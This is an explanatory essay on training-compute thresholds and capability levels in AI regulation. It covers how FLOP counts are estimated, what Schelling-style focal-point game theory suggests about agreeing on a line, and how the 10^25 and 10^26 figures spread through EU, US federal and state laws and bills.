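# Compute thresholds and capability levels as focal points for AI regulation

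## Training compute, capability levels and the problem of agreeing on a line

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation above which a rule applies to an AI model. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of October 2023 had one at 10^26. AI companies also draw lines in their own safety policies, but they base them on dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and list the safeguards a model needs once it has such an ability. Both kinds of line mark the point at which a developer's duties change. The exact position of a compute threshold is partly arbitrary, since hardly anyone thinks that crossing 10^25 operations turns a harmless model into a dangerous one. This raises the question of what use such a line can be.

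Suppose two regulators, in different countries, and three companies that train large models all want some limit on the dangerous ones but haven't agreed where to set it. One regulator would set the limit low because it would rather examine too many models than miss a dangerous one. The other has a small staff and would set it high. One company sells in both countries and mostly wants them to require the same paperwork. Its two rivals would hold a model back for safety tests, but only if they expected the other companies to do the same. More research might eventually show all five where the danger starts. Until then, they can keep arguing about the best limit or adopt one that they can all recognize.

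### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training repeatedly runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the text better. Nearly all of the arithmetic is on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the total number of operations and is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Because a compute threshold is set in total FLOP, a faster chip reaches it sooner but doesn't change it.

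For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of the count:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes two, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this estimate, leaving out some computation that grows with the length of the text because it is small for most large models. Researchers still use the formula, and *UberWeb* (2026) applies it to a table of open models. Models known as mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters.

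Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model makes a convenient example, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both of the numbers the formula needs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's published figure is also 3.8 × 10^25, though this is weak confirmation because Meta may well have used the same formula. The model's training compute is therefore nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

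Outsiders often have less information. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods of a research group that tracks AI training, describes a second method for such cases, which is to multiply the number of chips by the running time and the chips' top speed, then take 30 to 50% of the result, because large training runs never keep every chip fully busy. Even when a developer publishes all the details, Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three either way. When the group has to guess at the hardware and the training time, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4, the allowance grows to a factor of 31, which is wider than the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26.

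Even a developer with perfect records needs to know which computation to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found no standard method. They favoured counting only pre-training, the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% more compute and developers repeat it many times for the same model. A recital of the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Two regulators could therefore set the same numerical threshold but cover different models.

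### What the numbers mean in chips and money

10^26 is ten times 10^25, which is easy to miss in this notation. Meta trained its largest model on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in the main configuration each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second. Dividing a training run's total operations by that speed gives the chip-hours it needs. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the hourly rent of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026.

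| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Time on 16,384 chips without a break | 18 days | 177 days |
| Rent at October 2025 prices | $12 million | $118 million |
| Rent at March 2026 prices | $16 million | $163 million |

These estimates are rough, and others differ. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a 2024 piece by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the cost of 10^26 operations at $69 million, or $104 million with 50% added for bugs and failed starts. Most of the difference comes from the speed of the chips. Clark assumed that developers would use a less precise number format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast. A plain count of operations treats both formats the same. None of the figures covers salaries or earlier experiments.

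Clark estimated that very few American companies had by then spent $100 million on one training run, while many companies had spent more than $10 million. The choice between the two thresholds is therefore largely a choice about how many companies to regulate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists no model with an estimate above the higher threshold, 10^26, until xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025.

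### Capability levels

A capability level is a defined degree of dangerous ability that calls for specified safeguards once someone judges that a model has reached it. For instance, a developer might write that if a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, the developer will protect the model's parameters from theft and offer the model only to customers it has vetted.

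A capability level is much closer to what people fear than training compute, which is only a measurable proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler lay out the links between compute and risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to go with more ability, and more ability tends to go with more risk. Each link has exceptions, and risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack.

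Compute has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training begins. A developer planning a training run has already chosen the number of parameters and tokens, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use, and security can be in place during training. Testers can't find out whether a model can break into networks until the model exists, and by then the developer has spent the money and a thief could steal the model. The tests also take effort and judgement. Heim and Koessler would have testers first fine-tune the model and improve it in other ways to bring out everything it can do, and two careful teams could still disagree about whether the result counts as breaking in "without human help".

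Forecasting makes training compute a slightly better guide to capability. Before training its largest model, Meta's team fitted curves to results from small models trained with at most 10^22 FLOP and from its older Llama 2 models, and used them to predict the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The prediction was only slightly too low. That is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but it is much less clear that the method could predict a model's ability to break into a network.

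Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should first use a compute threshold to pick out the models worth a closer look, and then use capability tests to decide which safeguards each model needs. This seems sensible for one regulator acting alone, but it still leaves open how five parties would agree on the same line and why any of them would keep to it.

### Matching, cheating and trusting

Game theory separates these two problems. Suppose first that the two regulators care mainly about having the same threshold, so that each can rely on the other's test results and companies cannot seek out the looser rule. In each box of the table, the first number is the first regulator's payoff and the second is the second regulator's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters here.

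| | Second regulator picks 10^25 | Second regulator picks 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| First regulator picks 10^25 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First regulator picks 10^26 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination game with several stable outcomes, in which each party does best by matching the other. Once both have picked 10^25, neither gains by moving alone, and the same goes for 10^26. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one match to the other, just as with driving on the left or on the right. The regulators need something outside the payoff table to make one option stand out. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. *Communication and action predictability* retells the economist Thomas Schelling's standard example, in which two people have agreed on a time to meet in a city but not on a place, and both head for a famous landmark.

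Two competing developers may face a different situation, in which each can keep its models under an agreed limit or exceed it and gain a lead in the market.

| | Second developer keeps to the limit | Second developer goes over |
|---|---|---|
| First developer keeps to the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First developer goes over | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second developer keeps to the limit, the first gets 3 for keeping to it and 4 for going over. If the second goes over, the first gets 1 for keeping to the limit and 2 for going over. Going over is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the second developer, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition that each player does best by cheating alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when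 both cheat, and worst by cooperating alone.

In the second table, both developers gain by going over the limit, whether it is set at 10^25, 10^26 or somewhere in between. A clear line can help developers agree on a limit, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to keep to it. A fine worth 2 points would give them one by changing the payoffs. Going over would then bring 2 or 0, depending on what the other developer does, while keeping to the limit would bring 3 or 1. Repetition may also help, since developers train one model after another, and a company that cheats this year can expect its rivals to respond the next. A clear line is useful in both cases because somebody has to be able to tell who has crossed it.

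A third possibility is that developers would prefer to hold back together but are afraid to do so alone. Suppose each developer can either pause for safety tests or go ahead.

| | Second developer pauses | Second developer goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First developer pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First developer goes ahead | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. In Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt*, the hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Likewise, going ahead in this table has the same payoff whatever the other developer does. With these payoffs, pausing is the better choice only if the chance that the other developer also pauses is above two in three. The other developer is making the same calculation, so each must also estimate what the other expects it to do, and so on.

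Common knowledge would settle the matter. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Private messages cannot fully create it, because the sender of the last one cannot be sure that it arrived. Public events do much better. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed people short films in which two security guards saw a coffee spill. When the guards were in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that a chain of 18 beliefs about beliefs was justified, compared with 17.5% when each guard had watched from a hiding place. This setting is very different from one involving rival companies, and the participants were judging what other people knew without having anything at stake themselves. Still, people seem to treat a plainly public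 fact as something everyone can rely on.

A number in a published law is that sort of fact. Each of the three companies can read it, and each knows that the other two have read it. A company's judgement that its model has reached a capability level is closer to what the hidden guard saw, at least until the company announces it and others believe the announcement. Compute thresholds have a milder form of this weakness, because everyone knows the threshold but perhaps only the developer knows how much compute went into training a given model.

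Outsiders can't easily tell which of the three tables describes real developers, and the answer may differ between companies and from year to year. It matters a great deal for the choice the five parties face. A nuanced test, applied case by case, would track the danger more closely than a round number, but each party would have to guess how the others would apply it. Everyone can see a round number, even though it tracks the danger poorly. The main question is whether an arbitrary but visible line can coordinate conduct better than the nuanced test. The other is how the line weakens as developers learn to get more capability from less compute, companies stop just short of the number, and governments move or abandon it.

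## What makes a line a focal point

Thomas Schelling tested his idea of focal points by giving people puzzles that required matching the answer of a partner they couldn't talk to. He reported the results in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and McAdams reviews them in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) before applying the idea to law.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | Share who gave it |
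|---|---|---|
| Where in New York would you meet someone? | Grand Central Station | over half |
| At what time of day? | Noon | almost all |
| Heads or tails? | Heads | 86% |
| Name a positive number | 1 | 40% |
| Name an amount of money | 1,000,000 | 29% |

If 86% of people say heads, two strangers will agree about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number puzzle is more impressive, because two people picking blindly from all the positive numbers would practically never agree, yet about 16% of pairs would both say 1. Schelling's experiments were informal, but later researchers tested the basic result more carefully and confirmed it.

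Which choice seems obvious depends on who is choosing and what they know about each other. Schelling's participants chose Grand Central Station, though it is no better a meeting place than the Empire State Building. They all lived in New Haven, and the station was the most prominent place in New York that they had in common. People from another city might well have chosen somewhere else. Similarly, officials and engineers who write training compute as a power of ten would probably choose a power of ten, rather than a number like 3.7 × 10^25, if they had to match a foreign colleague's limit without communicating, much as Schelling's participants chose 1 and 1,000,000.

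Schelling also gave people a map and asked where they would go to find another parachutist who had landed somewhere on it. When the map had only one bridge, house or crossroads, people generally chose it. A single bridge only had to be the one place that both parachutists would notice and expect each other to notice, whether or not it was a good place to meet.

People who are trying to coordinate often give the answer they expect from others, even if a different one came to mind first. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked two groups to name a flower, among other questions. The 88 people in one group could answer however they liked, while the 90 in the other were told they would earn more if they matched an anonymous partner. In the free group 35.2% said "rose", compared with 66.7% in the matching group. The chance that two people would both say "rose" was therefore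 about 12% in the free group and 44% in the matching group. McAdams points out that many people who thought of some other flower must have said "rose" because they expected their partner to say it. A regulator could likewise choose 10^26 because it expects others to, even if it thinks the number is wrong.

### When the parties want different lines

Unlike the players in these puzzles, regulators usually care which answer they settle on. Suppose a strict regulator prefers a threshold of 10^25 and a lenient one prefers 10^26, but both would rather share either threshold than have different ones. The strict regulator's payoff comes first in each box.

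| | Lenient regulator picks 10^25 | Lenient regulator picks 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict regulator picks 10^25 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Strict regulator picks 10^26 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If they can't communicate and nothing makes either number stand out, game theory suggests that each will choose at random, picking its own favourite two times in three. They match only four times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3. A regulator would do better if both always chose the other's favourite, because it would then get 1. So if some cue points to one of the numbers, the regulator who prefers the other number still gains by going along with it.

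Schelling called this kind of situation tacit bargaining, and thought that the need to agree would usually outweigh the disagreement. In one of his experiments, person A had lost $16 and person B had found it. Each had to write down privately how much they insisted on, and they would get nothing if they failed to agree on a division. Just before they wrote, a mediator suggested $11 for A and $5 for B. Every participant accepted. Schelling's explanation was that people who need a signal to reach agreement can't be choosy about where it comes from.

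He thought the same reasoning applied when the parties can talk, since each compares an offer with what will happen if the talks fail. If both regulators expect to end up at 10^26 without a deal, the lenient one can wait.

Later evidence gives this part of the theory much less support. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had people choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, one of them the famous Sears Tower. When a match paid both players the same amount, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, enough for two random players to match 82% of the time. When a match on one building instead paid one player $101 and the other $100, with the amounts reversed for the other building, only 60% of 99 people chose the Sears Tower. If both kinds of player chose it equally often, they would match about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from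 random choice.

Crawford and colleagues only asked people to imagine playing this game, and people with real money at stake might try harder to match. But *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that raising the stakes increased coordination on the salient option only when the payoffs were equal. So the importance of AI safety is not in itself a reason to expect governments with different interests to settle on the same number.

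In some of the 2008 games, a payoff gap of only two percent made people match less often than if they had chosen at random. Overthinking can cause this. If each player expects the other to go for the extra money, each picks the option that pays the other more, and their choices don't match. They also fail to match if each picks the option that pays themselves more. Crawford and colleagues proposed that people reason this way, assuming others think about one step less far ahead than they do, and use a salient label only to break ties.

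Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, consider that conclusion too extreme. They point to a study by Faillo and colleagues in which players had to match on one of three options. One option paid 10 to the first player and 9 to the second, and another paid the reverse. When the third paid 9 to each, 69% of people chose it. When the third paid 9 and 8, it was still the odd one out, but only 5.6% chose it. People will apparently give up the chance of a slightly higher payoff for an option that treats both sides alike, but they won't choose an option just because it stands out.

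Governments rarely know exactly what a threshold is worth to one another, but conflicting interests may still make it harder for them to coordinate. Isoni and colleagues studied this kind of uncertainty with a game in which two players each claimed discs on a screen and earned money only if they didn't claim the same one. One disc lay closer to each player, which gave them an obvious way to share. When players knew only what the discs were worth to themselves, they coordinated no better than when both could see that their interests conflicted, and possibly worse. When neither player knew the exact values, closeness helped more, but they still coordinated less well than players with no conflict.

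### What a law can add

An announcement is a stronger cue than a skyscraper. McAdams, a law professor, describes an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which two players chose among three equally good options. When the experimenters publicly suggested one of them, matching rose from 40% to 98%. McAdams argues that law often works this way, by drawing everyone's attention to one outcome. Each person then expects the others to choose it and gains by choosing it too, even if nobody enforces the law or thinks it wise.

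McAdams borrows an example from Schelling, the white line down the middle of the road. Each driver would like more than half of the road but wants even more to avoid a collision, and the line sets how far over each expects the others to drive. McAdams also discusses medieval Iceland, where courts issued judgments for several hundred years without police to enforce them. A ruling still helped the winner rally his relatives and gave the loser's allies an excuse to stay away. McAdams suggests that both sides then expected the winner to fight if necessary and the loser to back down.

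A newspaper or a company could also draw attention to an outcome, but a law tends to get more publicity, partly because people have reason to find out what they might be punished for. A law is also usually the only official message on its subject. McAdams imagines a country choosing between three systems of measurement, each with many supporters. One more endorsement would make little difference, but a single government proclamation would stand out. If several governments endorsed different systems, official backing would no longer make any one of them stand out. AI developers are in roughly that position, because Europe has a threshold of 10^25 and an American order used 10^26.

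McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested the theory with a game in which the players' interests conflict, known as hawk-dove or chicken. For example, two drivers reach a crossing with a broken traffic light. Each wants the other to stop, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The players in the experiment saw neutral labels instead of "give way" and "insist", and each point was worth a dollar.

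| | Other player gives way | Other player insists |
|---|---|---|
| You give way | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| You insist | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player earns an average of 50 cents a round if both insist half the time, and a dollar if they flip a coin to decide who insists. But the player who loses the flip gets nothing that round, so they might be tempted to insist anyway.

McAdams and Nadler recruited 103 undergraduates and had most of them play about nine rounds, each against a new anonymous opponent. In some sessions, a spinner publicly pointed to one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other gives way. In others, a student "leader" wrote the recommended outcome on a blackboard. The experimenters chose some leaders by lottery and others by their scores in a quiz on a recent election. They secretly told the leaders what to write, so that the recommendations were the same in every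 version of the game. They told all the players they could ignore the message.

| Source of the recommendation | Share of choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None (matched against what other sessions saw) | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

All three kinds of message had a statistically significant effect. Leaders who had won a quiz did significantly better than the spinner, but not significantly better than those chosen by lottery. The players knew that the spinner was random and had no authority, so its success supports the claim that pointing to an outcome can be enough. The effect was useful but modest. If the two players chose independently, both would follow the spinner only about 42% of the time and the quiz winner about 58% of the time. A regulator might want considerably higher rates.

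Within an hour, the players also began to treat the recommendations as a matter of fairness, even though they were strangers and a spinner had chosen the recommendations. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated insisting as much less fair when the message had told the opponent to give way.

The skyscraper and hawk-dove results don't really contradict each other. The Sears Tower was salient, but no one had announced it as the answer. The spinner gave players a single, public message immediately before each choice, and two players who both insisted would lose money rather than just earn nothing. Neither experiment closely resembles a negotiation between governments. McAdams and Nadler avoided legal language, so the hawk-dove experiment tests one step in the theory and leaves open how well an actual statute would work. In two later experiments, reported in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the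 Law*, they held sanctions and legitimacy constant and found that a legal rule changed compliance only where the situation had an element of coordination.

### Five conditions and four candidates

This evidence suggests that a regulatory line is more likely to become a focal point if it meets five conditions:

1. It is unique. One bridge on the map brings the parachutists together, while two bridges would leave them guessing.
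2. It is simple to state, so that it survives being passed from person to person.
3. Everyone can observe who has crossed it. Drivers can see at once whether an oncoming car is over the white line.
4. It is publicly known, so that each party can count on the others knowing it.
5. It isn't much worse for one party than the alternatives. If the white line left too little room for a car, drivers on that side would ignore it.

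A line could meet all these conditions for being focal and still be badly placed. Some of the conditions are also better supported than others. The experiments bear directly on uniqueness, publicity and conflict of interest, while the case for simplicity and observability rests more on reasoning about what happens outside the laboratory.

The table applies the conditions to four possible lines: a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a ban on all training, a ban on models that pose an "unreasonable risk", and a named capability level such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help.

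| | Unique | Simple | Observable | Publicly known | Not much worse for one party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Only if people already favour it | Yes | Partly | Yes, once in a law | Doubtful |
| No training at all | Yes | Yes | Partly | It could be | No |
| "Unreasonable risk" | No | In words only | No | The words are, once in a law | Unclear |
| Named capability level | Not without a shared definition | Sometimes | Only after testing | If the developer publishes it | Depends on who reaches it first |

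A limit of 10^26 does well on simplicity and publicity. Its weakest point may be observability. With Epoch AI's threefold margin of error, a model that outsiders estimate used 1.5 × 10^26 could have used anything from 0.5 to 4.5 × 10^26, which spans the limit. The limit also affects companies unequally, because a firm that has already bought the chips for such a large training run would lose a great deal, while one that can't afford the run would lose nothing.

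No other line is as unique as "no training at all", since there is only one zero. It is also somewhat easier to monitor, because inspectors would only have to find a large training run, not measure it. But it would burden a company whose business is training models far more than a government with no AI industry, and the skyscraper experiment suggests that much smaller differences can spoil an agreement. Taken literally, it would also ban training spam filters. An exception for harmless models would require the parties to agree on a definition of "harmless".

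Almost everyone can accept a ban on "unreasonable risk" because each party can read it in its own way. But two developers can then release very different models and each honestly believe that it has complied. The phrase is therefore a weak focal point unless a court or a regulator with a long record of decisions has given it a shared meaning.

A capability level falls between the two. "Can break into well-defended networks without human help" is more specific than "unreasonable risk", and it is easy to see why it matters. But developers may disagree about which networks count as well-defended, so two of them may use the same name for a level and still draw the line in different places.

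None of the four lines meets all the conditions. A published compute threshold meets them better than "unreasonable risk" does and, for now, better than a capability level, even though capability is more directly related to the danger. Comparing the threshold with a total ban is harder, because a ban stands out more but would face much stronger resistance.

### Why this exponent and not the next?

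*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a total halt has the deeper advantage of being obvious, so a person who hears a distorted version can work out the original and correct it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The post compares the spread of a policy to the game of Telephone, in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it from one to the next. In politics some of the garbling is deliberate, since people adjust a proposal to suit themselves and companies lobby for exceptions.

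The post's example of such a policy is "Shut it all down". According to the post, a halt that takes effect only when AGI models show "unprompted deception and power-seeking" is a bad candidate because it has several free variables, which are details that people can set to their own advantage, such as how much deception is enough. A FLOP limit also has one, its number. A company that has planned a run of 5 × 10^26 operations will ask why the limit is 10^26 rather than 10^27, and roundness doesn't justify the choice. In the post's terms, a FLOP limit can't be a Schelling point until its number has become a "Schelling number".

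This is a good argument against expecting people to converge on 10^26 independently. The preference for round numbers rules out 3.7 × 10^25 but leaves 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27, and two regulators choosing at random from those four would match one time in four. The argument is less convincing as a case for the total halt. The slogan leaves nothing to specify, but the post describes the policy as a pause on all AI research involving "smarter-than-human systems", and somebody would have to decide which systems those are.

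A number can also become a focal point because enough people repeat it or a legislature enacts it, even if it wasn't the natural choice at the start. People then have a reason to use 10^26, which is that everyone else already does. This reason is circular, but so is the reason for driving on the right in a country where everyone else does. The spinner's result was also arbitrary, and players still followed it more often than chance would predict. A legislature can single out a compute threshold in the same way, and 10^26 did spread from one government document to others.

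Enactment can therefore make a number focal, but the number can still be changed. The company with the large training run still gains from a higher limit and can keep asking for one. A second government can enact a different number, which brings back the problem of the two bridges. A limit of zero is somewhat harder to change, because any training at all plainly breaks it, whereas raising a limit from 10^26 to 10^27 looks like a small amendment. The reply to the LessWrong argument works best when the parties care more about having a common number than about which number it is, and when the main governments have enacted the same one.

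### Knowing who has defected

In a stag hunt, where developers worry only that the others won't hold back, a public rule may do a lot to keep them to a line by changing what they expect. McAdams and Nadler describe an experiment by Bohnet and Cooter on a game of this type, in which everyone did best if all took a risky cooperative option. Bohnet and Cooter gave the safe option a 10% chance of a 200-cent "punishment" but also raised its payoff by 20 cents, so that it was worth the same on average. Significantly more people then cooperated. As McAdams and Nadler point out, some of them may simply have disliked the gamble, so the rule may not explain the whole increase.

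A prisoner's dilemma is harder. In the earlier example, each developer got 3 if both kept to the limit and 2 if both exceeded it, while one who exceeded it alone got 4. If the game is repeated, each can adopt the policy "I will keep to the limit until you exceed it, and after that I will exceed it too." A developer who cheats then gets 1 point more in that round and 1 point less in every later round.

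For this policy to work, the developers need a clear idea of what counts as cheating. If they have only promised to train "responsibly", one of them can build a much larger model and claim to have kept the promise. The other can retaliate, even though the first may have acted honestly, or let it pass and encourage more of the same. A limit of 10^26 removes most of that doubt, provided that both developers know how much compute the other has used. It doesn't have to be the best limit for this purpose. The same policy could sustain many different limits, and the developers need a focal point to settle on one.

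How well this works depends on how much the future matters and how likely cheating is to come to light. Let δ be the weight that a developer gives to each round compared with the one before, and p the chance that the other developer detects a violation. The later rounds are together worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present one, so keeping to the limit is the better choice when

p × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

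With δ = 0.8, the later rounds together count four times as much as the present one, so a one-in-four chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. With δ = 0.5, detection has to be certain. Below that, even perfect detection fails, because the gain from cheating outweighs anything the other developer can do later. This is the case for a company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead, and agreeing on the threshold's exponent will not make it stop.

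Overestimating an honest rival's compute can end cooperation just as a real violation would. If estimates are off by a factor of three, this could easily happen to a company training slightly below the limit. Inspections or reliable reporting would help detect violations and confirm when companies have complied.

When players give too little weight to future payoffs, somebody has to change the present ones, and McAdams is clear that his theory doesn't replace sanctions in such cases. The fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must be more than the 1 point gained by exceeding the limit. The 2-point fine in the earlier example therefore works only if the regulator catches more than half of the violations. If it catches one in four, the fine has to be more than 4 points.

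## How 10^25 and 10^26 were chosen and copied

The American threshold came first. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. A much lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. Renting the chips for that much computation would cost about $120,000 at October 2025 prices, which many university laboratories could afford. The drafters presumably worried that a small model with specialised training could help someone design a pathogen, even though a general-purpose model of the same size would be of little use for this.

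The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. It required the Commerce Department to write a technical definition of the models that companies had to report, and 10^26 applied only until the department did so. The best clue to the drafters' thinking is probably how the threshold compared with existing models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was about five times higher. As far as outsiders could tell, no existing model had reached it. The government would get early notice of the next generation of models, while companies would have nothing to report about the current one.

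European negotiators settled on 10^25 less than six weeks later. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold. The European Parliament later asked for duties on everyone who developed a large general-purpose model, while France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The December deal set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to the second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless the developer can show that it poses no such risk. A compute threshold suited this compromise because it allowed binding rules that would reach only a few companies.

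The Commission said at the time that nobody understood models above 10^25 well enough to rule out systemic risks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell between the two thresholds. That fits the purposes of the two texts, since Europe wanted to regulate models that companies were already selling and the United States wanted advance warning. Clark predicted in 2024 that the European threshold would cover more companies than officials expected, and guessed that Mistral, a French developer, would be one of them.

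In July 2025 the Commission added a third number, 10^23 operations. Its guidelines treat training at that scale as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers of such models must document how they trained them and respect copyright. The American order had used the same number for a different purpose, to identify dangerous biological models.

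### How 10^26 outlived the order

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, about a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model with a public estimate above 10^26 operations. The order also required companies to report training that was still under way, so they may have filed some reports that the public never saw. California's legislature had already used the number in SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that also required the training to have cost more than $100 million. Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $104 million, with an allowance for failed starts, so the two tests would at first have covered much the same models. The bill also covered some fine-tuned versions of large models, with thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a model's size was a poor guide to its risk.

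A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that would have required a licence to send the parameters of the largest closed models abroad. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. By then, the order, the California bill and the export rule had all failed.

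The 10^26 threshold returned on September 29, 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed. The same day, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that would make developers submit models above 10^26 for government testing before release. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. According to *The new frontier*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the two states started with quite different definitions, duties and penalties, and an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated then brought New York into line with California. Illinois passed the third state law, SB 315. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes it as the only one in the country that requires independent safety audits.

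In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft's rules for the largest models closely track the three state laws, and they use the same 10^26 threshold. In July, the two sponsors turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

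| Text | Date | Compute line | Revenue or spending test | What crossing the line brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Reports to the government on training and tests | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Deal in December 2023, law in 2024 | 10^25 | None | Risk assessment, incident reports, security | In force |
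| California SB 1047 | August 2024 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Training cost above $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, audits | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | January 2025 | 10^26 | None | Export licence for the parameters of closed models | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | July 2025 | 10^23 | None | Basic duties for general-purpose models | In use |
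| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | 10^26 | None | Federal testing before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 10^26 | As in California | Much as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
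| South Korea's AI decree | January 2026 | 10^26 | None | Risk assessment and incident monitoring | In force |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue test for large developers | Transparency, incident reports, outside audits | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's framework | June 2026 | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year | Testing, publication of results, independent evaluation | Company proposal; a draft bill followed |
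| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 10^26 | Heavier duties for large developers, on California's pattern | Transparency and independent audits | Signed |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | 10^26 | Two tiers by revenue and spending | Transparency; audits and outside verification for larger firms | Introduced in the House |

The duties in the table vary much more than the thresholds. US lawmakers agreed on which models deserved attention long before they agreed on what to do about them. Depending on the rule, crossing 10^26 could mean filing a report, applying for an export licence, publishing a safety plan or waiting for a federal test.

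### Did anyone choose 10^26 in order to match?

All nine American laws, rules and bills in the table use 10^26, but eight of them copied the number, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of a focal point than nine separate choices would be. Schelling's participants wrote down their answers without seeing anyone else's, while every American drafter after October 2023 could read the earlier texts. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the thresholds in later American bills back to Biden's order.

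The wording confirms that drafters copied. The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", which also covers chips that do some of the work in whole numbers. Europe's Article 51 counts only floating-point operations. California's statute, in the copy on the legal database Counsel Stack, uses the order's phrase, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The two texts share much else. Both define a foundation model by the same three features, including being "designed for generality of output", and both count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original training run.

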